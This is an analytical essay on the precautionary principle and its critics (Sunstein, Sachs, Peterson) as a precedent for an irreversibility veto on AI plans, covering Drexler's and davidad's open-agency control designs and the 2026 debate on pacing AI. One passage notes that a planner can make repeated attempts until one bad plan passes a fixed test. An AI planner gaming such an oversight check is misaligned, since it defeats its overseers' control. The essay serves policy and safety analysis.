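# The precautionary principle and its critics as a precedent for vetoing irreversible AI plans

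## What is the precautionary principle, and why apply it to AI plans?

The precautionary principle is a family of rules for what to do when something may cause serious harm and the science is incomplete. Under the mildest versions, uncertainty about a threat is no reason to withhold protection. Stronger versions treat uncertainty as a reason to require protection, and whoever wants to go ahead with the suspect activity must first show that it is safe. Versions of the principle have appeared in national environmental laws since around 1970 and in international agreements since the 1980s. Critics call it vague or paralysing, and some call it incoherent because holding back can also cause harm.

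The dispute may now apply to artificial intelligence. Some designs for advanced AI separate drawing up a plan from judging it and carrying it out, and people may be unable to judge the plans well. One response would be an *irreversibility veto*, a rule that rejects any plan whose effects nobody could undo, whatever benefits it promised. This rule most resembles the stronger forms of the precautionary principle, which regulators and philosophers have had decades to test and criticize.

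### From West German clean-air law to Rio

*Late lessons from early warnings*, a 2001 European Environment Agency study of hazards that governments recognised too late, traces the precautionary principle as an explicit concept to West Germany in the 1970s. Scientists and officials there were trying to explain *Waldsterben*, the death of forests, and suspected air pollution before they could prove it was the cause. They called the concept the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, the principle of foresight or care in advance.

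The precautionary principle entered West German law with the clean-air act, which should be dated to 15 March 1974, the date in the German environment agency's own entry, Umweltbundesamt's *Federal Immissions Control Act*. The European Environment Agency also gives 1974, but the OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* gives 1970. The act's stated purpose was to protect people, animals, plants, soil, water and air from harmful effects and to prevent such effects from arising. Sweden had the idea earlier, though not the name. Under its Environmental Protection Act of 1969, the OECD notes, authorities could impose protective measures or a ban without demonstrating that an impact would occur, as long as the risk was not too remote.

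According to the European Environment Agency, a 1985 report on the act expanded the German doctrine beyond the question of when to intervene. It added monitoring for early signs of danger, support for cleaner production, and proportionality, which means that the cost of preventing a hazard should not be out of proportion to the likely benefit. The principle therefore took cost into account early on. Critics often attack a rule that ignores cost, which is closer to some later wordings.

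In *When I use a word . . . . The Precautionary Principle*, Aronson dates the first English-language documents on the principle to 1982, the year of the United Nations' World Charter for Nature. In November 1987, ministers from eight coastal states met in London for the Second International Conference on the Protection of the North Sea. In their *Ministerial Declaration* (1987), they accepted that protecting the sea might require controls on the most dangerous substances "even before a causal link has been established by absolutely clear scientific evidence". They aimed to cut the total amount of persistent, toxic and bioaccumulating substances reaching the water by about half between 1985 and 1995. They set a stricter rule for dumping. From January 1989, no material was to be dumped at sea unless there was no practical alternative on land and it had been shown to the competent international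 bodies that the material posed no risk. This rule reversed the burden of proof more than ten years before the text that made the phrase "precautionary principle" famous.

Governments extended the idea to the whole environment at Rio de Janeiro in June 1992. Under Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason for "postponing cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation". States must apply this approach "according to their capabilities", so poor countries are expected to do less than rich ones.

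### Three strengths of wording

Many campaigners thought this did not go far enough. In January 1998 the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN) gathered 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and activists at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. According to SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), the participants complained that under risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis, new products got the benefit of the doubt and victims had to prove what had hurt them. In their statement, they called for precautionary measures against threats to health or the environment "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically", and placed the burden of proof on the proponent of the activity.

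Brent Blackwelder, then president of the campaign group Friends of the Earth, put the principle still more strongly in 2002. He said that if an activity risks significant damage and the science about that damage is uncertain, decisions should prevent the activity "unless and until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur".

| | Rio, 1992 | Wingspread, 1998 | Blackwelder, 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
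| Harm that sets it off | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | Any threat of harm to health or the environment | Significant damage to health or the environment, including for future generations |
| Costs | Measures must be cost-effective | No mention | No mention |
| Burden of proof | No mention | On the proponent | On the proponent |
| Standard of proof | No mention | No mention | Evidence that the damage will not occur |
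| Upshot | Uncertainty is no excuse for delay | Precautionary measures should follow | No activity until the proof arrives |

The OECD describes Rio as a negative statement and Wingspread as a duty to act. A government could comply with Rio and still do nothing, provided its reason was something other than uncertainty, such as expense. Wingspread seems to rule this out, but its wording is only that measures "should" be taken. It also includes a call to examine all the alternatives, including no action, which would be odd if action were always required.

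Blackwelder's version differs again in its standard of proof. Normally, a proponent who bears the burden of proof has to make the case to some agreed threshold, and loses if the evidence falls short. Criminal courts have one of the highest thresholds, proof beyond reasonable doubt. Blackwelder's wording, read literally, requires certainty that no harm will occur, which empirical science never provides. The objection that precaution would stop all progress is therefore fair to raise against this wording, but it is a poor reading of Rio.

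### A harm, a level of evidence and a remedy

The OECD cites a count of at least 19 definitions of the precautionary principle. The philosophers Per Sandin, in 1999, and Neil Manson, in 2002, found that the definitions share a structure: if an activity threatens a certain kind of harm, and the evidence for the threat reaches a certain level, then a certain remedy follows. The definitions differ in the kind of harm, the level of evidence and the remedy, which can be as mild as paying for research or as severe as a ban.

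The European Environment Agency counts John Snow's response to cholera as an early case of precaution. In September 1854 the disease was killing hundreds of people in one district of London. Snow, a physician, found that nearly all of 83 victims had drunk from the same pump in Broad Street. He recommended removing its handle, and the authorities did so the next day. His evidence was a correlation with no known mechanism (Robert Koch announced the cholera bacterium thirty years later), and most medical opinion was against him. Weak evidence was enough because removing the handle was cheap and easy to reverse, and if Snow had been wrong, some Londoners would have walked further for water. The case would look different if the only remedy had been to evacuate the city.

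Versions of the principle also differ in function, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*. Some are rules for choosing an action. The best known of these is *maximin*, which selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

Other versions of the principle are rules about evidence. Scientists ordinarily try hardest to avoid false alarms, where they find an effect that doesn't exist. A regulator might reasonably worry more about misses, where a harmful substance passes as safe, and so accept weaker evidence of danger. Similarly, toxicologists set a limit for people by dividing the dose that seems acceptable in animals, usually by 100. If animals tolerate 50 milligrams, the limit becomes half a milligram. This limit is an assumption to act on until better data arrive, and setting it doesn't require believing that one milligram would hurt anyone.

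The remaining group consists of procedural rules, which govern how people reach a decision. One reverses the burden of proof, which also gives companies a reason to study whether their products are safe. When a product counts as safe until someone proves otherwise, its maker may prefer not to know. On one reading, Rio is also a procedural rule, since it removes a single argument, "we are not yet certain", from the debate. The philosopher Martin Peterson formulated another in 2003, which rules out any act with any chance of an outcome worse than some fixed level. It only eliminates options and doesn't determine which of the rest to take. Of all the versions in the philosophical literature, it comes closest to a veto on AI plans.

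How much such rules can help depends on what the decision-maker knows. Decision theorists speak of *risk* when the possible outcomes and their probabilities are both known, as in roulette. They speak of *uncertainty* when the outcomes are known but the probabilities are unknown or only partly known. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson gives the example of a dying lake. One group of scientists thinks that adding iron acetate will save it, another that it will recover anyway, and a third that it will die whatever anyone does, and there is no sound way to assign probabilities to the three predictions. Under *ignorance*, even the list of possible outcomes is incomplete.

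The principle applies mainly to the last two conditions. According to an OECD summary, a UNESCO commission on the ethics of science in 2005 left quantifiable risks to ordinary risk management and excluded purely imaginary dangers. That leaves threats that have some scientific support but cannot be reliably quantified. Ignorance is the difficult case, because a rule based on comparing worst cases cannot account for one that nobody has thought of. Even so, the first recommendation in the European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* is to respond to ignorance as well as to risk and uncertainty.

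### Judging plans that people cannot judge

In *The Open Agency Model*, the Oxford researcher Eric Drexler argues against building advanced AI as a single agent with hidden goals and plans. He proposes instead that a person supply a goal and generative models return many different plans for reaching it. Independent critics compare the plans, and most of the plans are discarded. Other systems then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, within a budget and a deadline, while monitors check the results. The same very capable model could fill the roles of planner, evaluator and executor, since, as Drexler warns, "division of labor does not imply division of competence." In his later *Role Architectures* (2023), humans still choose among the plans, and AI helps evaluate and explain them.

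*An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, published by David Dalrymple (davidad) in December 2022, sets out a related but more mathematical proposal. It separates learning, which produces a statement of what people want and a model of the world from data, from planning against that model and from acting in real time. Before anything runs, the people affected receive reports on the proposed policy and on where the world is heading without it, and decide together whether to go ahead. In 2024, Dalrymple marked the proposal as largely outdated by a successor programme, Safeguarded AI.

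Both designs rely on human judgement where it may be weakest. People can tell whether a new drug works, but it is much harder for them to assess a plan to reshape an economy over thirty years, made by a system better at planning than any person. A fluent explanation of the plan may persuade people without helping them understand it. davidad calls people's informal ways of evaluating outcomes "buggy and inconsistent", and considers asking them to evaluate plans even worse. davidad's remedy is a formal property, checked by mathematical proof, that would rule out some of the worst outcomes and guarantee a basic minimum of good ones. The whole design depends on the hypothesis, among others, that someone can write down such a property.

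An irreversibility veto is a cruder substitute that neither design contains. Instead of judging whether the outcome is good, the evaluator would judge whether people could get back to where they started if they came to regret it, and would refuse the plan if they could not. This is attractive because nobody needs a theory of the good in advance; people can look at the results and then decide. But the substitution helps only if reversibility is easier to judge than goodness, and it may not be. Judging whether people could undo a change also requires forecasting the world after a superhuman plan, and the answer depends on what "undo" means and how much effort counts as too much. The closest thing in davidad's design is a limit of some decades on the top-level policy, to contain the harm from locking in a mistake. Unlike a veto, which allows no compromise, the limit has a length that is itself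 a compromise.

A veto on irreversible AI plans closely resembles the precautionary principle. Both involve a harm, a remedy and a standard of evidence. For the veto, the harm is an irreversible effect and the remedy is refusal, but someone must still decide how strong the evidence of irreversibility has to be. Like Peterson's rule, the veto excludes some options and gives no guidance on the rest. If the planner has to show that its plan is reversible, it bears the burden of proof, as the proponent of an activity does under the Wingspread statement. Drexler already regards poorly explained plans as good candidates for rejection. The veto is closer in strength to Blackwelder's version of the principle than to the Rio Declaration's, because no expected benefit can justify a plan that fails the test.

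The veto is also narrower than the Rio Declaration in one respect, because Rio covers damage that is serious *or* irreversible and the veto covers only what is irreversible. It would allow a plan that causes terrible but reparable harm, and might block one that permanently eradicates a disease.

The two also respond to different gaps in knowledge. Environmental precaution deals with doubt about cause and effect, such as whether a chemical kills fish, when everyone agrees that killing them would be bad. With a superhuman plan, the forecast might be excellent, with a probability for every outcome in the planner's model, and people might still be unable to say whether they should want those outcomes. More research into causes, which usually accompanies a precautionary measure, would not settle that question.

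The setting also differs. A precautionary law covers a class of substances or activities, and legislators pass it in public, where opponents can contest it and later amend it. The Wingspread participants wanted the process to be open and democratic and to include the people a decision might affect. A veto on AI plans would work inside a technical system, on one proposal at a time, perhaps thousands of times a day. A refusal does less damage there, because the planner can produce another plan, whereas a company whose product is banned may lose years of work. But the planner can also make many attempts at a fixed test, and only one bad plan has to pass for the veto to fail.

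Rejecting plans has a downside, though, even when there are many to choose from. davidad wanted an AI system that could end a period of acute danger from AI without creating dangers worse than the status quo. If every plan that would end the danger also changes the world irreversibly, a veto on irreversible plans would reject them all and leave the danger in place.

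## Does harm on both sides make the principle self-defeating?

A veto can leave a danger in place. The precautionary principle faced the same difficulty long before anyone applied it to AI, because protective measures carry risks of their own. Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar who later headed the White House office that reviews federal regulations, argued in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that this makes the principle incoherent. His objection is that "it leads in no direction at all", rather than that it produces bad policies.

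### Arsenic in the water

Sunstein has no quarrel with mild versions such as Rio's, which he regards as a truism worth repeating to people who demand proof before they will act. His target is a strong version, under which the mere possibility of harm to people or the environment obliges governments to regulate, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. A risk needs some scientific plausibility to count, but very little. The argument then runs:

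1. The strong principle forbids any step that creates a possible risk of harm.
2. Every available step creates such a risk, including regulation and doing nothing.
3. So the strong principle forbids every available step.

The principle rules out every option, including doing nothing, so nobody can obey it. A merely strict rule would leave at least one option open, usually inaction.

The first premise goes a little beyond Sunstein's definition of the principle, under which governments should regulate risky activities. The premise follows only if regulations also count as risky activities. That seems natural, since people can die from a rule's side effects as well as from a chemical, but defenders of the principle can reject that assumption.

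Sunstein supports the second premise by describing three ways protection does harm. It can withhold benefits. Slow approval of medicines, for example, keeps good drugs from patients as well as bad ones. It can push people towards harmful substitutes, as when a country gives up nuclear power and burns more coal. It also costs money, and since poorer people tend to be less healthy, an expensive rule may cause deaths by lowering incomes.

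His example of arsenic in drinking water involves both substitutes and cost. In 2001 the Bush administration inherited a proposal to cut the American limit from 50 parts per billion to 10. The most pessimistic estimate was that the old limit caused more than 100 deaths a year. The most optimistic was that the new limit would save only five lives a year, or six according to Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, a shorter version of the argument. The new limit would cost over $200 million a year.

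Strong precaution would seem to require a lower arsenic limit, because nobody can rule out a hundred deaths. But Christine Todd Whitman, then head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), said in a television interview that the cost of removing arsenic had forced some water companies in the West and Midwest to close, and that their customers had dug private wells with worse water. A tighter limit might therefore give some people more arsenic.

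Regulatory spending may also cause deaths. The estimates Sunstein cites range from about $7 million to $50 million of spending per death. Dividing $200 million by those figures gives between 4 and 29 deaths a year. Sunstein endorses none of the estimates and says that both the effect and its causes are in dispute. He claims only that reasonable people believe in the effect, which is enough under a principle that requires acting on speculative evidence. Since both limits might kill people, the strong principle rules out both.

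Comparing the harms on each side could help. On the same numbers, if we leave the wells aside, a limit that saves 100 lives and causes at most 29 deaths is worth having for safety alone, but one that saves five lives and causes 29 deaths is not. The strong principle, as Sunstein defines it, counts every plausible risk but provides no way to weigh one against another.

The bioethicists Søren Holm and John Harris raised a related problem in a 1999 letter to *Nature*. They observed that uncertainty about genetically modified plants was greatest before anyone had made one. A principle that forbids going ahead under uncertainty would have prevented the first experiment, and so the data that might have removed the uncertainty. In a 2002 article on treatments to lengthen human life, they wrote of a "precautionary paradox". Unlike Sunstein's argument, theirs does not need harm on both sides and applies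 whenever evidence of safety comes from doing the thing in question. It is also easier to answer, because a weaker principle can permit small, contained experiments. Critics replied that Holm and Harris had attacked strong versions of the principle and overlooked weaker ones.

### Why the principle still seems to give answers

Sunstein argues that so many governments and campaigners feel guided by the principle, even if it forbids everything, because people notice the risks on only one side. People mind losses more than they value equal gains, so they worry about patients harmed by a new drug but hardly notice patients who would have recovered with a drug that never reached the market. They also tend to think that nature is benign and that humans add the danger. Vivid hazards draw their attention away from dull ones, which is why plane crashes worry the public more than heat waves.

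People also focus on how bad an outcome is and forget how unlikely it is. During the sniper attacks around Washington in October 2002, residents took precautions out of proportion to the danger. Sunstein thinks it highly likely that some of these precautions, such as extra driving, put residents at greater risk. Finally, people look at one problem at a time and miss a remedy's effects elsewhere.

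If the paralysis argument is sound, this account explains why the principle still appeals to people, but it doesn't support the argument itself. Biases can also work against precaution. Sunstein grants that officials can be short-sighted and that people are often too optimistic about their own chances. The legal scholar David Dana has defended precaution as a corrective for such biases, because people avoid a certain loss today even when accepting it would avert a larger, uncertain one later. Since biases run in both directions, listing them doesn't show whether a particular decision is biased toward precaution or against it.

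The objection does show that anyone applying a precautionary rule should ask which risks have been left out. A veto on irreversible plans is very prone to overlooking risks, because the evaluator examines the plan but nobody examines the consequences of refusing it.

### Which premise to give up

Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, accuses Sunstein of attacking a straw man. Sachs points out that Sunstein's definition resembles Blackwelder's statement and a declaration from a 1994 conference on European seas, under which "even a small amount of doubt" is enough to stop an activity if its worst case is sufficiently bad. Such statements have had little influence on American law. Sachs's own strong principle applies only to *serious* threats, and it creates a presumption in favour of regulation that the activity's proponent can overcome.

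If only serious and credible threats count, the first premise is false as Sunstein uses it. Officials deciding about arsenic could consider cancer and ignore the effect of lower incomes if they judged the evidence for that effect too weak. Sachs gives the example of phthalates, chemicals that soften plastic and can disrupt the development of sex organs. US Congress banned several classes of them from children's toys in 2008. Manufacturers might have switched to something worse, but Sachs sees no reason to give that speculation the same weight as a documented harm.

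This seems right, but it defends Sachs's definition better than it defends the Wingspread statement, which Sachs treats as the standard strong version and which refers to threats of harm without specifying that they be serious. Officials also have to apply the filter evenly. A regulator who accepts weak evidence that a chemical is dangerous but demands strong evidence that banning it is dangerous is again looking at only one side.

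Another reply accepts that there are risks everywhere but denies that they are usually equal. The philosopher Daniel Steel and the economist Alan Randall have both made versions of this argument. So have Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner, who, as Sachs reports, found that many supposed trade-offs between risks were hypothetical, never appeared in practice, or were resolved by sensible regulation. Critics of precaution often cite the insecticide DDT, since banning it could mean more malaria. The 2001 Stockholm Convention on persistent pollutants restricted DDT worldwide but let countries register to keep using it against mosquitoes. Regulation has hidden benefits as well as hidden harms, and counting only one of these is misleading. For example, rules that reduce carbon dioxide emissions tend to reduce sulphur dioxide too.

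Sunstein replies that once defenders compare the sizes of the risks, they have refashioned the principle into something sensible but no longer distinctive. He is right that the comparison is what lets them escape paralysis. They therefore need an account of how to compare risks, which "better safe than sorry" does not include. Steel offers one, a consistency test that belongs with the weaker versions of the principle.

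The philosopher Stephen John has suggested that governments may have a stronger duty not to harm people than to benefit them. On this view, a death from a chemical that the state allowed onto the market counts for more than a death that an unapproved invention would have prevented. This would weaken the second premise considerably, because many of the "risks" of regulation are only benefits that people miss out on.

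But this deals with just one of Sunstein's three kinds of harm. If an expensive rule closes a family's water company and they end up drinking from a worse well, they have been harmed, not just denied a benefit. It is also unclear what counts as the state's own doing. If the government stops a company from selling a medicine to a dying patient who wants it, the government has done more than fail to help, so a duty not to harm could count against the ban.

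Sachs's main reply is that the strong principle applies the burden of proof to a particular class of acts, such as selling a drug, spraying a pesticide or opening an airport, and does not require regulators to prove that each regulation is harmless. This rejects the weakest step in the first premise, which treats a regulation as one more activity under the same principle.

Medical licensing shows that legislators can choose a precaution even when lives are at stake either way. Licensing bars untrained people from performing surgery, but it also reduces the number of doctors, so some patients go without care. According to the official figures Sachs cites, 65 million Americans lived in areas short of health professionals, and those areas needed another 16,643 primary-care doctors. All fifty states still require a licence and make applicants prove their competence.

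The applicant also does not have to prove that there is no risk. Legislators set the standard, which can be a list of safety requirements or even a cost-benefit test. Under REACH, the European Union's chemicals law, a manufacturer can get permission to keep selling a substance of very high concern by showing, among other things, that the substance's benefits to society exceed its costs. While the evidence is coming in, the default can be milder than a ban, such as a warning label.

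Sachs also argues that requiring a regulator to weigh everything can paralyze it as effectively as requiring it to avoid every risk. When he wrote, the American chemicals law of 1976 required the EPA to prove "unreasonable risk" and weigh the alternatives before it could restrict a chemical. The agency had ordered tests on about 200 of some 84,000 chemicals.

The burden-of-proof reply defeats the charge of incoherence, since Sachs can say without contradiction that precaution requires testing a drug before sale rather than selling it untested. But it doesn't explain why the burden should fall on whoever wants to sell the drug. Someone has to decide in advance that untested drugs are a worse problem than late ones, and that decision may be wrong. Sachs also admits that there is nobody to bear the burden for an earthquake or an epidemic, since nobody proposes one, and that requiring official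 approval for every proposal would be slow and expensive. He would reserve the strong principle for serious threats that lighter methods cannot handle.

### When waiting also kills

These replies work best when the harm on one side of the decision is trivial, speculative or easy to repair. Suppose instead that a new drug might cure a fatal disease or might kill the patients who take it, with credible evidence for both.

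Screening out minor or far-fetched threats no longer helps, since both threats are serious and plausible. The appeal to imbalance fails when the two losses are close in size or when people disagree about how to compare them. John's duty still favours holding back, if withholding the drug counts as failing to benefit, but people die as a result, and the more deaths there are, the harder this is to accept. Sachs's rule would also still block the sale until the company has made its case, and patients would die in the meantime.

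American drug regulators have responded by speeding up their reviews. They run three programmes to get important drugs to market sooner, but under all three, a manufacturer still cannot sell a drug until the regulators approve it. They sped up reviews because they compared the harms on both sides and concluded that delay was too dangerous for some diseases, not because the principle required it.

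Irreversibility does not settle the choice between selling the drug and withholding it either, because a death from a side effect and a death from waiting are equally permanent. A rule that rejects every option with a permanent loss would reject both, and Sunstein's paradox would return in a narrower form. The veto on AI plans avoids contradiction as Sachs's principle does, by testing proposals and exempting refusals. The exemption makes the veto usable, but whether it is justified depends on what happens to people when a plan is refused.

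### Should anyone slow down AI?

Few decisions fit this description better than whether to slow AI development. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that states already have a legal duty to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. They say the precautionary principle has spread from environmental law into public health and become a general principle of international law. They argue that so many experts are alarmed about AI that the danger meets the Rio Declaration's threshold of serious or irreversible damage, so disagreement about its probability doesn't excuse inaction. They add that the human right to life obliges states to act and lets people take them to court if they don't.

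Druzin and colleagues quote Vanuatu's ambassador, who warned climate negotiators in 1991 against waiting for conclusive evidence: "The proof, we fear, will kill us." They would put the burden of proof on developers and keep AI products off the market until their possible harms, including extinction, are "fully understood". They concede that states have not accepted shifting the burden this way in general. Taken literally, the standard is close to Blackwelder's, and no developer could meet it.

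The opposing case used to rest on doubt about the danger. In 2019 Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, warned that precaution would hold back innovation, growth and social progress because of "exaggerated fears of AI". The legal scholar John McGinnis similarly weighed the certain benefits of AI against an existential risk on which there was no consensus. If they are right about the danger, Sachs's first reply settles the question, since there is a credible threat on only one side. But if the danger is credible, the prospect of slower growth is a weak argument against precaution.

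Druzin and colleagues reply to these critics by citing Sunstein himself, who later accepted an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for potentially catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign probabilities. This helps them less than they suggest because, as Sachs notes, Sunstein applies it only where the cost of reducing the danger is not huge and the money isn't needed for more pressing problems. Sunstein's principle could support inspections and safety tests, but it would support a long halt only if the halt were cheap.

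The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose earlier work did much to draw attention to extinction risk from AI, thinks a long halt could be extremely harmful. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he grants that superintelligent AI might kill everyone, but points out that about 170,000 people die every day without it, and that it might cure disease and reverse ageing. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, rather than to Russian roulette, as others have.

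His simplest model covers people now alive, who have on average 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, if all goes well, their death rate falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old and stays there, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, so *x* must be below 97 per cent. This threshold depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If success added only 20 years, the threshold would be one in three.

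Launching now or never are not the only choices, so Bostrom adds the option of waiting while safety research reduces the risk. The best delay is then

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln [ *p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ]

where *p* is the risk of catastrophe today, *r* the rate at which research shrinks it, *m*₀ the yearly death rate before launch (1 in 40) and *m*₁ the rate afterwards (1 in 1,400). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the model says to launch immediately. The formula gives these delays:

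| Risk of catastrophe today | Risk shrinks by 10% a year | Risk shrinks by 50% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 7 months |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

The formula also implies that, whenever waiting is worthwhile, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*), however dangerous the technology was to begin with. If research removes a tenth of the risk each year, that level is about 19 per cent. Below that level, the harm from ordinary deaths during another year of waiting outweighs the benefit of reduced danger.

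Many people would find a 19 per cent chance of universal death appalling, and one assumption behind it, a constant death rate of 1 in 40, or 2.5 per cent a year, looks too high. The world has 170,000 deaths a day, which comes to about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75 per cent of the population. The constant rate gives the right average lifespan by assuming too many early deaths, so it exaggerates the harm of a short delay. With a death rate of 0.75 per cent, the same formula would favour waiting until the risk had fallen to about 6 per cent. The death rate among people now alive would rise as they aged, so 0.75 per cent is no better as a permanent figure, but it is closer for the next few years.

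In Bostrom's other refinements, caring less about the distant future favours a later launch, at least if life afterwards is no better than life now. Caution about gambling with the years one already has also favours a later launch. Giving priority to the worst off favours an earlier one, since people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. These differences expose a weakness in the surgical analogy, because a launch would affect eight billion people at once, many of them young and well, rather than one patient who has agreed to the operation.

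The model deliberately counts only people who already exist, which is its largest omission. The version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that Bostrom posted online warns that it leaves out factors needed to judge which timeline is best all things considered. Extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing, and Bostrom showed in 2003 that if those generations count, even a very long delay can be worthwhile provided it lowers the risk. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström called the accelerationist position he found in the 2026 paper "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

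The appeal to imbalance does not settle the question of AI. Each camp can say that the harm on one side far outweighs the harm on the other, but they disagree about which side that is. Some of the disagreement is about facts, such as how quickly safety research reduces the danger, but much of it is about whether people who may never be born have a claim on those now living, a question that better forecasts would not resolve.

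Maximin fares no better if we consider only people now alive. The worst outcome of building superintelligence is that they all die soon, and the outcome of never building it, in Bostrom's view, is that they all die within a lifetime. We can rank these outcomes by counting years of life or future generations, but then the choice of what to count determines which is worse.

The duty not to harm gives the clearest support for slowing down. A company that launched a system that killed everyone would have done something much worse than a company that failed to cure cancer. A government that banned the research would be in a more awkward position, because it would be keeping sick people from a possible cure. The burden of proof also fits AI better than climate change, because AI's developers are identifiable and can run tests and publish the results. But developers would still need a standard to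 meet. Requiring that a system be "fully understood" would stop development indefinitely, and a threshold of 19 per cent would permit a risk that few voters would knowingly accept.

### A wait of months

The two sides differ in one respect, because a delay can end but a launch that kills everyone cannot be undone. That does not help people who die during the delay, and Bostrom doubts that delays always end. He writes that a temporary pause could become a permanent ban, or push the work into secret or military programmes. Chips and algorithms might also keep improving during a pause, making progress more sudden when it resumed. He gives no probabilities for these risks, but under Sunstein's version of the strong principle they would still count against a pause, just as the risk of extinction counts against building. An even-handed version would require evidence for the risks on both sides.

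Bostrom does favour a pause, and thinks it is most useful in the first weeks or months after a highly capable system is built. Before the system exists, researchers have to guess what it will be like. Once it exists, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with their work, so he expects safety to improve very quickly during those first weeks or months, fairly quickly for about another year, and then more slowly. He sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The precautionary paradox of Holm and Harris applies here too, because much of the evidence that could justify going ahead comes only from building the system. Researchers could still gather that evidence under a rule against deploying the system too early, but not under a rule against building it.

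Proposals in 2026 moved towards waits of this kind. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September, although Häggström had counted him among the accelerationists earlier in the year. Amodei opposes a general pause, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) he proposed a law with compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training. The law would also impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successor.

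David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to protect themselves. Sunstein had made a similar complaint about European farmers, who kept out American competitors by invoking precaution against genetically modified crops. The suspicion is reasonable, but a proposal can be good even if its supporters stand to gain from it.

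A limited wait is easier to defend than either an immediate launch or an indefinite halt, because the harm from the delay is limited too. Over 90 days, about 15 million people die worldwide, or 0.2 per cent of humanity. Even on the very generous assumption that superintelligence would have saved all of them from its first day, and that the wait delayed it by the full 90 days, the wait would save more of the people now alive than it lost if it lowered the chance of universal death by more than 0.2 percentage points. Counting future generations would strengthen the case. Nobody knows how much 90 days of testing would achieve, and several such waits in a row would lose more lives, but people can at least make this comparison and revise it as results come in. A strict veto on irreversible plans would block the launch whatever the results, because waiting would not make the launch easier to undo.

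## Is the principle inconsistent with rational choice?

Sunstein argued informally that the strong principle forbids every option, and defenders could answer by changing what counts as a threat or who bears the burden of proof. A formal argument is harder to answer in these ways. Peterson (2006), in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, proved two impossibility theorems, each showing that no decision rule can satisfy both a minimal version of the precautionary principle and a set of other conditions. Peterson thinks any reasonable decision rule must meet those other conditions, so he rejects the principle.

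The theorems against the precautionary principle apply to it as a rule for choosing between acts, so they leave rules about evidence and procedure untouched. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (Boyer-Kassem 2017) points out that they show only that the principle conflicts with other things people want from a decision rule, not that it contradicts itself. A defender can keep the principle by giving up one of those things, and the dispute is about how much would be lost.

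### A thousand deaths or a million

In Peterson's framework, each act leads to an outcome that depends on the state of the world. Some outcomes are bad enough to count as "fatal", though the boundary may be blurred. The decision-maker only needs to judge whether one thing is more likely than another, without assigning numerical probabilities.

The first theorem concerns a version of the principle called PP(α). Write F(X) for the likelihood that act X has a fatal outcome. PP(α) then has two clauses:

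- If F(X) > F(Y), then Y is better than X.
- If F(X) = F(Y), then X and Y are equally good.

Peterson pairs this with a *covariance* condition, under which an act is better, other things being equal, the less likely its bad outcomes are. Suppose act X could produce a better outcome *b* or a worse outcome *w*, and *w* is more likely. A second act that produces *b* wherever X would produce *w*, and *w* wherever X would produce *b*, must then be better than X.

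Let 1,000 deaths and 1,000,000 deaths both count as fatal, and compare two acts:

| | State 1 (probability 0.6) | State 2 (probability 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Act X | 1,000,000 deaths | 1,000 deaths |
| Act Y | 1,000 deaths | 1,000,000 deaths |

Suppose act X has a 60% chance of causing a million deaths and a 40% chance of causing a thousand, while act Y has the same outcomes with the probabilities swapped. A fatal outcome is certain either way, so F(X) = F(Y) = 1 and the acts are equally good under PP(α). By covariance, however, Y is better because it makes the million deaths less likely. The expected number of deaths is 600,400 under X and 400,600 under Y.

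Peterson's original proof also assumed that people can rank all acts in a consistent order. Stewart's *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (2024) shows that PP(α) and covariance are enough to produce the contradiction. So the theorem refutes PP(α), since hardly anyone would give up covariance to save it.

The contradiction comes from the second clause, however, which few defenders of precaution need. Someone who fears catastrophes can still consider a million deaths worse than a thousand, even if both exceed some threshold. Stewart acknowledges that a defender might reject the clause and appeal to other considerations when the likelihoods are equal. Comparing the number of deaths would be enough to remove the contradiction.

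Taken alone, the first clause still ranks a 50 per cent chance of a million deaths as better than a 51 per cent chance of a thousand, if nobody dies otherwise. This ranking is consistent, but no health minister could defend it. A precautionary rule has to depend on how bad the fatal outcomes are as well as how likely they are.

### Trading death against fever

Peterson's most cautious formulation, PP(δ), avoids that problem by comparing only fatal outcomes that are equally bad. It also ignores negligible chances and small differences. With numbers for convenience, let *p*(X) be the chance that act X has its fatal outcome, ε the smallest chance that matters and δ the smallest difference that matters. Then:

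If *p*(X) ≥ ε, *p*(Y) ≥ ε and *p*(Y) − *p*(X) ≥ δ, then X is better than Y.

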